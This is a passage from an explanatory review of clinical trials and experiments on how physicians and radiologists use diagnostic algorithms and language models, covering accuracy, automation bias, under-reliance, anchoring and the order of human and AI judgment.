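The scoring may also have favoured the model. The findings for and against the three diagnoses were worth up to 12 points, while the final diagnosis was worth only 2, and a missing entry scored zero. A language model can fill in every box in seconds, whereas a physician with about nine minutes per case may know why a diagnosis is unlikely without writing it all down. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer than those without it, but the interval, from 0.7 to 2.8, is too wide to tell whether GPT-4 helped.

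The Prof. Valmed trial scored only the diagnosis, and the algorithm did not outperform assisted physicians. This is consistent with the objection, but the trial also used different software and cases.

A model may also have been trained on a published case and its solution. According to *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, GPT-4 was significantly worse at diagnosing unpublished cases than published ones. Such exposure doesn't explain the 92%, because Goh and colleagues used cases that had never been made public. Knitza and colleagues did use published cases, which if anything should have helped Prof. Valmed, but it got only a third of them right.

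The most important objection is that someone has already collected the facts in a written case. The cases in the GPT-4 trial came from real patients and included their history, physical examination and test results. Goh and colleagues replaced some medical terms with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash", so that the wording wouldn't give away the diagnosis. But a physician had noticed the rash, and others had decided that it belonged in the summary. In a sense, the 92% is the combined score of GPT-4 and everyone who examined the patients and wrote up the cases. Goh and colleagues warn against taking this score as support for diagnosis without a physician.

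### When the physician has to collect the facts

DDX-BRO, a trial with real patients in four Swiss emergency departments, avoids most of these objections (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*). The software it tested, Isabel Pro, lists possible diagnoses for the symptoms a physician types in. In an earlier review, Isabel Pro had the highest accuracy of all the programs of this kind studied, at 89%.

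The departments alternated between periods with and without the software. During periods with the software, a junior doctor questioned and examined the patient, entered the findings that seemed relevant and received the list. The 1,204 patients had complaints that are hard to diagnose, such as abdominal pain, fainting or fever without a known cause. Hautz and colleagues recorded who died, needed unscheduled care or received a different diagnosis within 14 days, or went unexpectedly from a ward to intensive care within a day. At least one of these happened to 18% of patients in each group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.30.

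Hautz and colleagues suggest why the software did well on written cases but not here. In a written case, doctors can only make errors of reasoning, which a list of diagnoses can partly correct. In an emergency department, they also make mistakes because they fail to collect a relevant fact, or because they are looking after several patients at once and being interrupted. The software can't do much about a missing fact because it depends on what the doctor types in.

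The trial could still have missed a modest benefit, because it was designed to detect a drop of 5 percentage points in the share of patients with a bad outcome. That outcome was also a rough measure of diagnostic error. When other doctors reviewed a sample of records, they found a missed opportunity in only 54% of those with a bad outcome. A senior doctor discussed every patient with the junior doctor, which probably left fewer mistakes for the software to correct. Isabel Pro is not a conversational language model, and Hautz and colleagues note that newer kinds of support might have different effects.

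DDX-BRO has no result for the algorithm alone. Hautz and colleagues plan to report separately how often the software's list contained the final diagnosis. Even that figure would depend on the doctors, because they chose what to enter into the software.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison with a language model. In spring 2025, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by a language model, which answered their questions but volunteered no diagnosis. The doctors had to decide what to ask and which examinations to request. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions and examinations. The assistant had no access to the written case behind the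 simulation, and nobody had to write a prompt for it.

The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points. For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was 9.2 points, which could be due to chance.

However, the doctors weren't allowed to look anything up in the consultations without the assistant. In the Prof. Valmed trial, physicians gained almost 12 points from their usual resources alone. The two trials measured accuracy differently, but much of the benefit seen with the assistant could come from having any help at all. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

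The gains were largest in the hardest quarter of cases, at 43.9 points. In the easiest quarter, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast because Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how badly the unassisted doctors had done. Some cases will have looked hard only because a few doctors happened to do badly on them, and results for those cases would have improved even without the assistant.

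The assistant also ran in the background of the other 120 consultations, so the researchers could score it on all 260. They found no significant difference between assisted doctors and the assistant alone. The odds of a correct answer were 1.24 times as high for the assisted doctors, but the interval, from 0.45 to 3.44, is wide enough to include a clear advantage for either side. Even when scored alone, the assistant was listening to a doctor's questions, so the trial doesn't show how well it would do if it had to question the patient itself.

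The assistant produced suggestions even when the doctors couldn't see them, so the trial also shows how seeing them affected the doctors' decisions. When the assistant's main suggestion was right, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it in 47 of 73 consultations (64%) if it was hidden and in 73 of 89 (82%) if they could see it. When the suggestion was wrong, seeing it raised agreement by about the same amount, from 19 of 47 (40%) to 29 of 51 (57%), though this increase was not statistically significant.

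## Why do physicians reject right output and follow wrong output?

Physicians often give an algorithm's output too much or too little weight. The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output changed their opinions but did not make them more accurate on average.

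### The chest X-ray experiment

Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with either the algorithm's output or the clinical history, and some with both. The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, the vital signs and the laboratory results.

The algorithm, CheXpert, is an academic model from 2019 that estimates the probability of several common findings from the image alone. The radiologists knew it had no access to the patient's history. Before they started, they read how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research, looked at 50 examples of its output and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it inaccurate, so general distrust probably doesn't explain the results.

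For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely she thought it was to be present, and then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. A yes-or-no answer alone would hide a partial change of mind. If the output raises her estimate from 10% to 40%, she has used the information, even if she still decides against a CT scan.

Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the output to see how it changed their opinions. Thirty-three radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the output and then with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient only once, so memory could not affect their answers.

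The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital, so accuracy here means agreement with experts. Those experts may be wrong, but several other ways of setting the standard gave similar results.

When radiologists saw the algorithm's output, the average gap between their probabilities and the algorithm's shrank by 18%, so they clearly took notice of it. But their average distance from the reference standard did not change significantly. Seeing the clinical history reduced that distance by 4%, which suggests that radiologists have useful information that the algorithm lacks. They also took about 4% longer when they saw the output.

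On average, the gains and losses from showing radiologists the algorithm's output roughly cancel. The output improved decisions when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent, but worsened them when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, while those who had been confident that nothing was there made worse decisions after seeing it.

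### Too little weight, sometimes in the wrong direction

Someone who used the output ideally would not do worse on average for having seen it. To find out what the radiologists did instead, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two weights, b and d, in this equation:

**log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the output) + d × log(own odds)**

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds of disease before she sees the output. If the output is independent evidence, an ideal reasoner multiplies her own odds by the likelihood ratio, which means b = d = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for the output and 0.88 for the radiologist's own opinion, so she gave her own opinion nearly full weight and the output about a quarter of the weight appropriate for independent evidence.

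Underweighting alone can't explain the harm. A radiologist who gives the output too little weight still benefits from it, because she moves in the right direction but stops too soon. In the model, the harm appears only if she also neglects correlation, treating the output as independent of her own reading although both are based on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues compared a model with this error to two that accounted for the correlation, and the first fitted the radiologists' answers best.

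Correlation neglect can even make a radiologist change her mind in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a tumour, and she notices a kind of shadow for which the algorithm usually returns a tumour probability of 60%. For this patient, it returns 30%. That is low given the shadow, perhaps because the texture looks more like a scar, so she should become less worried. If she compares the 30% with the 10% average instead, she becomes more worried.

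The radiologists in the experiment made a similar mistake. When the algorithm's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own on average, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what correlation neglect would do to them, and compared the actual change in error with the change for an ideal reasoner. Error here is the distance from the reference standard, in percentage points:

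| Effect of treating the output as independent | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, too far | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The output would have helped an ideal reasoner in all three groups, but the radiologists gained in only one, and their combined losses in the other two were about as large as that gain.

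These results depend on an estimate of what an ideal reasoner would have concluded. Agarwal and colleagues calculated this estimate from the algorithm's output and the probabilities the radiologist gave without seeing that output. They assumed that her probabilities captured everything relevant that both she and the algorithm had seen. They also didn't preregister this part of the analysis. The finding that output in the middle of the range did harm doesn't depend on this estimate, because it comes from directly comparing readings with and without the output.

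### Two errors that can partly cancel

Kong and colleagues showed in theory that distrust can protect a physician who counts the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, the radiologist who counted the shadow twice arrived at 67% instead of the correct 40%.

Now suppose that she makes the same mistake but gives the algorithm only half its weight on the log scale. Halving a logarithm means taking the square root, so she multiplies by √6, or about 2.45, instead of 6:

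1/9 × 3 × 2.45 = 0.82, a probability of 45%.

This is much closer to 40% and below the 50% at which her hospital does a biopsy. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would arrive at about 38%.

If a trainer persuaded this radiologist to trust the algorithm fully but didn't mention overlap, she would go back to 67% and the patient would have an unnecessary biopsy. But if the two pieces of evidence were independent, 67% would be correct, and the patient would miss a biopsy he needed because of her caution. And when she moves her estimate in the wrong direction, underweighting only makes that move smaller.

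### Should radiologists work beside the algorithm?

Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculated, for each level of the algorithm's output, whether it would be best to leave the decision to the algorithm, to a radiologist who had not seen the output, or to one who had. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the assumed cost of missing a finding.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the algorithm should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the output. Even where the output made radiologists more accurate, the algorithm alone usually did better. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and the algorithm should mostly decide separate cases.

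This advice holds only if the errors persist. If radiologists used the output ideally, many more cases would go to assisted radiologists. Their behaviour may also change with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the algorithm's flags for blood clots in the lungs, but only 12% by the second year.

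The calculation also treats one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist has to report on the whole image. If the algorithm cleared the lungs but gave an uncertain result for the heart, the radiologist would have to open the X-ray anyway. Radiologists who knew they received only the cases with uncertain results might also read them differently. Agarwal and colleagues leave these complications to later work and say that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI.

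### Why experience doesn't predict who benefits

The averages combine radiologists who reacted very differently to the output. About 48% of those in the experiment did better with it, and it would be useful to predict which ones. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for predictors in the readings of 140 radiologists from the same experiment, covering all 324 patients and 15 findings.

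Yu and colleagues measured how much the output reduced each radiologist's error on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects ranged from −1.295 (more error) to 1.440 (less error). Many of the 15 findings are rare, so average errors without the output ranged only from about 6 to 14 points, which makes these effects larger than they look. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from −8.9 to 5.6. Some of this variation is chance. After adjusting for that, Yu and colleagues estimated that the output reduced error by an average of 0.47 points for the half of the radiologists who benefited more and increased it by 0.36 for the other half.

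Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest radiology, nor having used such tools before predicted which radiologists benefited. When Yu and colleagues combined all three in one formula, the radiologists it predicted would benefit more gained no more than the others.

Yu and colleagues showed that the apparent link between lower skill and greater benefit from the output came from using the same X-rays to measure both. Measured this way, a radiologist appeared to gain about 0.36 points more from the output for every additional point of error without it, which matched the common expectation that weaker radiologists benefit most.

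The hardest cases in the Spanish trial of simulated consultations raised a similar problem. A radiologist who misreads several X-rays by chance will probably do better the second time even if the output is useless, so she looks like a weak radiologist whom the algorithm helped. Yu and colleagues therefore measured skill on one set of X-rays and benefit on another, and the link between skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who read X-rays well without the output generally also read them well with it.

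The same effect could exaggerate the harm that Agarwal and colleagues found when confident radiologists saw the algorithm's output. If a radiologist gave a very low probability partly by chance, her next reading would tend to be higher with or without the algorithm. The study's finding that output in the middle of the range does harm is less vulnerable to this effect, because that analysis grouped readings by the algorithm's probability rather than the radiologist's.

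Radiologists' awareness of their own accuracy may predict how much they benefit from the algorithm better than their experience does. According to Agarwal and colleagues, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the radiologist data by Daniel Martin, found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense, since a radiologist has to know how good her own opinion is before she can judge when to abandon it. But a hospital can't learn this from a CV. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with and without the algorithm, on cases like those she will see at work, before deciding whether to give her the output.

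### What happens when the output is wrong

Yu and colleagues also found that the algorithm's errors strongly affected the radiologists. When the algorithm's probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, its output reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, but when it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by almost 17 points. Overestimates generally did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

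Such large errors were rare, affecting only 371 judgments, compared with 176,130 in which the algorithm was within 20 points. Other researchers have therefore deliberately introduced errors.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. In fact the researchers had made up the system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Among the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

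| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People usually cite the last column as evidence of automation bias. The middle column shows that all three groups also rated about a fifth of the mammograms incorrectly when the right answer was on the screen. If these rates apply to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the second set, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of that set correctly and the very experienced about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%.

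Dratsch and colleagues found that more experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions. This need not contradict Yu and colleagues, who measured the average benefit from an algorithm that was seldom badly wrong, so being better at resisting its rare errors would hardly affect the result.

The experiment doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no readings without suggestions for comparison. The radiologists might have misrated some of the 12 mammograms even without the wrong suggestions, and the correct suggestions may have raised their accuracy on the others. So the drop in accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% could reflect both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that a system that is wrong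 in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use.

In another mammography experiment, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an algorithm's marks while a device tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the algorithm missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The absence of a mark seems to have been enough to cause these errors of omission. The researchers deliberately included more algorithm errors than readers would meet in practice, so the result is a poor guide to how many cancers readers would miss in a screening programme.

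### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

Physicians may follow wrong advice from people as readily as wrong advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Because only the label changed, the result can't come from differences in how people and software express themselves.

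This weakens the idea that physicians over-rely on algorithms because they have a special faith in computers. Physicians who are unsure take advice, and some of it is wrong. Warnings about AI may therefore do little good unless they also help physicians recognise wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had already received such warnings. Their randomised trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual resources. One group received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three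 of the six cases.

The physicians did not have to read or accept the recommendations, but those who received altered ones still scored lower, averaging 73.3% compared with 84.9% for the other group, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. These scores cover all six cases, but only three had altered recommendations. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the altered cases by about 23 percentage points.

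As in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, neither group worked without the model, so this gap may include the benefit of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. Wrong recommendations still influenced physicians who had 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, and they might have done worse.

### When outcomes contradict the algorithm

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians notice that an algorithm is wrong when they can see what happens to their patients. In two experiments, a simulated AI system classified fictitious patients as highly sensitive or hardly sensitive to a treatment. The classification was wrong, because all patients were equally sensitive. The physicians treated one patient after another and saw the result each time, so they had the information they needed to discover the error.

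The medicine worked moderately well for both groups of patients in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians generally trusted the classification in both experiments and struggled to learn from the results. In the second, they also failed to realise that the medicine didn't work.

Physicians may miss a wrong label partly because one patient's outcome is weak evidence. If a "highly sensitive" patient recovers, the label seems right, and if a "hardly sensitive" one recovers too, the physician can attribute it to luck. To discover the error, she has to compare the two groups' recovery rates, and she may have no reason to do so while she believes the label. Learning would probably be even harder in a real clinic, where results arrive weeks later and patients differ in many other ways.

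These experiments all used output that the researchers had invented, altered or selected for its errors. With real software, the rate of over-reliance can be much lower. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. That is still a lot of patients, but the rate is far below the roughly 80% of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists got wrong when Dratsch and colleagues showed them wrong output.

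### How under-reliance and over-reliance can both be true

The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected mostly showed under-reliance, while Knitza and colleagues found mostly over-reliance in their trial of Prof. Valmed. Both results could be right, because a physician can make both errors while weighing the output the same way.

Suppose a radiologist always gives the algorithm's output 0.26 of its proper weight, as in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, and orders a CT scan when she thinks the chance of a tumour is above 50%. The algorithm flags two patients. Each flag is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, so it should multiply the odds of a tumour by 6, but at her weighting it multiplies them by only 1.6.

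She had put the first patient's chance of a tumour at 45%. After the flag, she raises it to 57% and orders a scan, but he is healthy. She had put the second patient's chance at 20%. The flag should raise it to 60%, but she raises it only to 28% and sends him home with a tumour. A researcher who counted her decisions would record one case of over-reliance and one of under-reliance, though she underweighted the output both times.

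An ideal reasoner would also have ordered a scan for the first patient, and with more confidence, at 83%. Following wrong output is therefore not always a mistake in reasoning. Sometimes the evidence available at the time supports the wrong conclusion, and only an observer who knows the diagnosis can call the decision over-reliance. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by defining automation bias as giving the output more weight than one's own evidence, whatever the outcome, whereas Dratsch and colleagues counted wrong answers.

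A physician's confidence matters as well as her weighting. In the example, the flag changed the decision for the patient she was nearly undecided about. But people don't always keep the opinions they are most certain of. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 US residents judged from photographs whether people were over 21, then saw an algorithm's verdict and could revise their answers. They hardly changed their answers when the algorithm confirmed a confident opinion, and changed them most when it contradicted one.

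If radiologists behave similarly, wrong output will do the most damage where they were confident and right. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the output worsened the judgments of radiologists who had been sure that nothing was there. But judging age from a photograph is very different from radiology, and the participants saw only "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", while the radiologists saw a probability.

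How often the algorithm is wrong determines which error does more harm in total. Take a physician who accepts 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 10% of right ones. Among 1,000 patients, her decisions would be wrong in these numbers:

| Algorithm's accuracy | Wrong output accepted | Right output overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as a good product might achieve | 30 | 95 |
| 70%, as in the mammography experiment | 180 | 70 |

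With the accurate algorithm, she makes three times as many mistakes by overriding right output as by accepting wrong output, but with the poor one, accepting wrong output looks like the main problem. Experiments with many planted errors are good for testing whether physicians can be misled, but they are a poor guide to which kind of mistake a hospital should worry about more. Severity also matters, since 30 missed tumours could well be worse than 95 unnecessary scans.

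The task and the form of the advice probably matter too. A radiologist can check a flag against the X-ray, but the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues could not see how sensitive a patient was and had to infer it from the results of treatment. A radiologist given a probability can move part of the way towards the algorithm, as Agarwal and colleagues observed, whereas she can adopt a BI-RADS category or a named diagnosis without forming an answer of her own. No experiment here varied the task and the form of advice while holding everything else constant, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

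### Why a better algorithm has to contradict the physician

*The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an algorithm can outperform physicians only if it sometimes contradicts them, because one that always agreed with them could never correct them. But physicians don't know how to use output that conflicts with what they believe.

In the earlier example of 100 invented X-rays, the physician and the algorithm disagreed on 25, and the algorithm was right on 15 of those. It could improve her decisions only in these disagreements. She may have heard that it is 85% accurate, but when they disagree it is right only 60% of the time.

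Suppose a new algorithm replaces it and is right about 95 X-rays. Both the physician and the algorithm are right about 77, only the physician about 3, only the algorithm about 18, and neither about 2. They disagree on 21 X-rays, and the algorithm is right about 18 of them, or 86%. She should now accept its answer in most disagreements. But each one still looks the same to her, as output that contradicts her reading of an X-ray she has just examined. If she overrides the new algorithm as often as she did the old one, she loses much of the new one's benefit.

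Marwaha and colleagues conclude that algorithms must make accurate recommendations and also change physicians' minds when the physicians are wrong. They suggest rethinking the design of algorithms, the training of physicians and the way the two work together, perhaps with structured protocols for handling disagreements.

Physicians would benefit from following the algorithm when they are wrong, but they cannot easily tell when that is. In the Spanish trial of simulated consultations, seeing the assistant's main suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. A more persuasive algorithm might raise agreement in both cases, and a physician who always followed it would be no more accurate than the algorithm. To do better, she needs some sign of which of them is right when they disagree, such as a detail in the image that she can check herself.

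## Does it matter who judges first?

Physicians agree with an algorithm more or less often depending on whether they see its output before or after judging the case themselves. The order probably has a smaller effect on accuracy, because an order that leads them to accept more correct output often leads them to accept more incorrect output too.

The order would make no difference to an ideal reasoner, because multiplying the odds by two likelihood ratios gives the same result whichever comes first. But people tend to anchor on the first estimate they consider, adjusting too little for later evidence.

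### How anchoring works in each order

In the earlier example of the 62-year-old man with the cough, the radiologist would put his chance of a tumour at 20% on her own, and the algorithm puts it at 70%. She orders a CT scan if her final estimate is above 50%. Suppose that whichever estimate she starts from, she moves 30% of the way towards the other.

With second reading, the physician records a 20% chance of a tumour before she sees the algorithm's output. The algorithm's estimate is 70%, so she raises hers to 35% and doesn't order a scan. With concurrent reading, she sees the 70% before she has formed an opinion. She starts from that number, lowers it to 55% because of what she sees in the image, and orders a scan. If the algorithm goes first and she only checks its result, she may never form her own estimate. She asks herself whether the marked shadow could be a tumour, and since it could,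 she accepts the result.

Because the physician committed to 20%, the man does not get a scan. He misses a test he needs if the shadow is a tumour, but avoids an unnecessary one if it is an old scar. Anchoring on her own estimate makes her dismiss the algorithm's output whether it is right or wrong.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons why people rarely reverse an answer. They don't want to waste the effort they have already put in, and they look for evidence that they were right. They also tend to regret a reversed decision more, even when the reversal improved the outcome. Reopening a finished reading also takes effort, as does returning to a task after an interruption.

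### Veterinary radiologists in one step or two

Fogliato and colleagues tested the first two orders on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and cats and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the algorithm's output from the start (one step). The other eight recorded their own answers, clicked a button to reveal the output and could then revise (two steps). The output showed the algorithm's confidence in each finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle.

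For each image, the reference standard was the majority opinion from 10 to 13 other readings by expert radiologists. The researchers deliberately chose many images on which those experts had disagreed.

| | Output from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the algorithm's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
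| Accuracy on less disputed findings, algorithm right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, algorithm wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the algorithm useful | 36% | 17% |

The algorithm alone was 94% accurate. High accuracy was easy to reach because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%.

A better test of anchoring is to compare findings just below and just above the 60% threshold. The algorithm's confidence was about the same for both, but only those above the threshold got a triangle. Radiologists in the one-step group, who had the output from the start, marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in the two-step group. The two-step radiologists hardly changed their answers after seeing the triangles, so most of the difference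 between their two rates probably comes from differences between the findings themselves. The larger difference in the one-step group suggests that the triangles influenced those radiologists.

Fogliato and colleagues were surprised by how rarely radiologists in the two-step group revised their answers. The group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the algorithm's.

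Anchoring almost disappeared for findings that need immediate care. The one-step group marked 67% of the urgent findings the algorithm flagged, and the two-step group marked 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder when more was at stake, but Fogliato and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation.

On less disputed findings, the one-step group was 2 points more accurate when the algorithm was right and 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences were real, showing the output from the start would improve accuracy as long as the algorithm was right more than two-thirds of the time. But the experiment was small, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

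Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected the two-step group to be much slower. Individual radiologists took from about one minute to more than six per image, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The one-step group may also have spent longer thinking about the output.

Their requests for second opinions fit that explanation. When radiologists marked a finding that the algorithm hadn't flagged, those in the one-step group wanted to ask a colleague 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the two-step group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. The one-step group seems to have treated disagreement as a reason to check, which is sensible when it's unclear who is right. But when the algorithm agreed with them, they asked less often than the two-step group (1% compared with 3%), so a colleague was less likely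 to catch a mistake that both had made. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these percentages are rough.

The radiologists had only one image per dog and no medical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

### A language model before or after the physician

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 US physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. This trial, mentioned earlier, tested GPT-4 with standing instructions for working with a physician. It used the same cases and scoring as the first trial by Goh and colleagues.

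In the model-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the chat and could use the model's suggestions while they wrote their answers. In the model-second group, 43 physicians first answered with their usual resources, then pasted in both the case and their answers. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, then list where its opinion and the physician's agreed and disagreed, and criticise each proposed diagnosis. The physicians then kept or revised their answers.

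Physicians scored 85% on average when the model went first and 82% when it went second. The adjusted difference was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial found no reliable difference between the orders. According to *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial's preprint, the researchers had planned for enough cases to detect a difference of 10 points. The trial could therefore have missed a smaller difference.

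Both groups scored higher than the 75% that Everett and colleagues report for physicians using their usual resources. There was no separate control group. The 75% is the average score of the model-second group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement could come from looking at the case a second time. The model alone averaged 87% (median 89.5%), and neither group of physicians outperformed it.

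The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the model-second group (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Because this was one of several secondary comparisons, it justifies running a larger trial but not preferring that order now.

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians readily revised their first answers. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. A likely reason is that the model gave them arguments about their own answers, while the radiologists saw only a percentage and a triangle. The physicians also had to decide explicitly whether to keep each set of answers.

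*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found more agreement when the physician went first, the opposite of the result with dog X-rays. Five physicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the suggestions of PULSE, a system based on a language model, and six could consult it throughout. The second group's diagnoses were less closely correlated with PULSE's but no less accurate. The order may not explain the difference, because there were so few physicians and all three trainees were in the second group, but committing to an answer first doesn't always make physicians resist the algorithm.

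### When the algorithm anchors on the physician

A language model given the physician's answer may anchor on it too. Everett and colleagues checked this in a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, by comparing the model's supposedly independent diagnoses with physicians' first answers. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not been given those answers and in 48% when it had, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first.

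When the physician's opinion influences the model's answer, that answer loses much of its value as a second opinion. Suppose a physician tells the model that she suspects pneumonia, and the model lists pneumonia first. She may take this as independent confirmation even though the model has partly repeated her own opinion, which is another example of correlation neglect. Software could probably fix this by sending the model only the case, storing its answer, and then showing it the physician's opinion.

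In the main analysis, model-first cases took 631 seconds on average and model-second cases 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the model-second group didn't follow the instructions, for example by not pasting in their own answers. Without them, the model-second average was 723 seconds, which is 92 seconds longer than the model-first average and a statistically significant difference. For 20 patients, that would add about half an hour.

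### Human-first and AI-first protocols

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for showing the output early. The paper calls this order "AI-first", but it is a form of concurrent reading, because the physicians saw the output together with the case and made the diagnosis themselves.

Cabitza and colleagues report that, in two experiments with simulated algorithms, AI-first protocols gave higher accuracy than human-first ones. They also gave higher accuracy than either the physicians or the algorithm alone. In one experiment, 12 radiologists judged 240 knee MRI scans, half in each order, with an algorithm that was right 80% of the time. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 heart tracings in one order or the other, with an algorithm that was right 70% of the time.

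Clinicians who answered first achieved complementarity in only three of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues collected. In the other four, the main problem was that clinicians relied too little on the algorithm, and showing them its output earlier might have reduced this.

Simulated output is a weak basis for deciding who should judge first. The researchers chose which cases the algorithm got wrong, and a real algorithm's mistakes may be harder to spot. The first five heart tracings also came with correct output, which gave the people reading them a reason to trust it.

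*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison, added a protocol called displacement. The physician judges the case and never sees the algorithm's output. If her answer differs from the algorithm's, a second physician judges the case without talking to her, and the majority decides. Displacement was the most accurate protocol for MRI (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), while showing the output from the start was the most accurate for heart tracings (82%). Asking physicians to commit to an answer and then showing them the output was not the most accurate protocol for any of the four.

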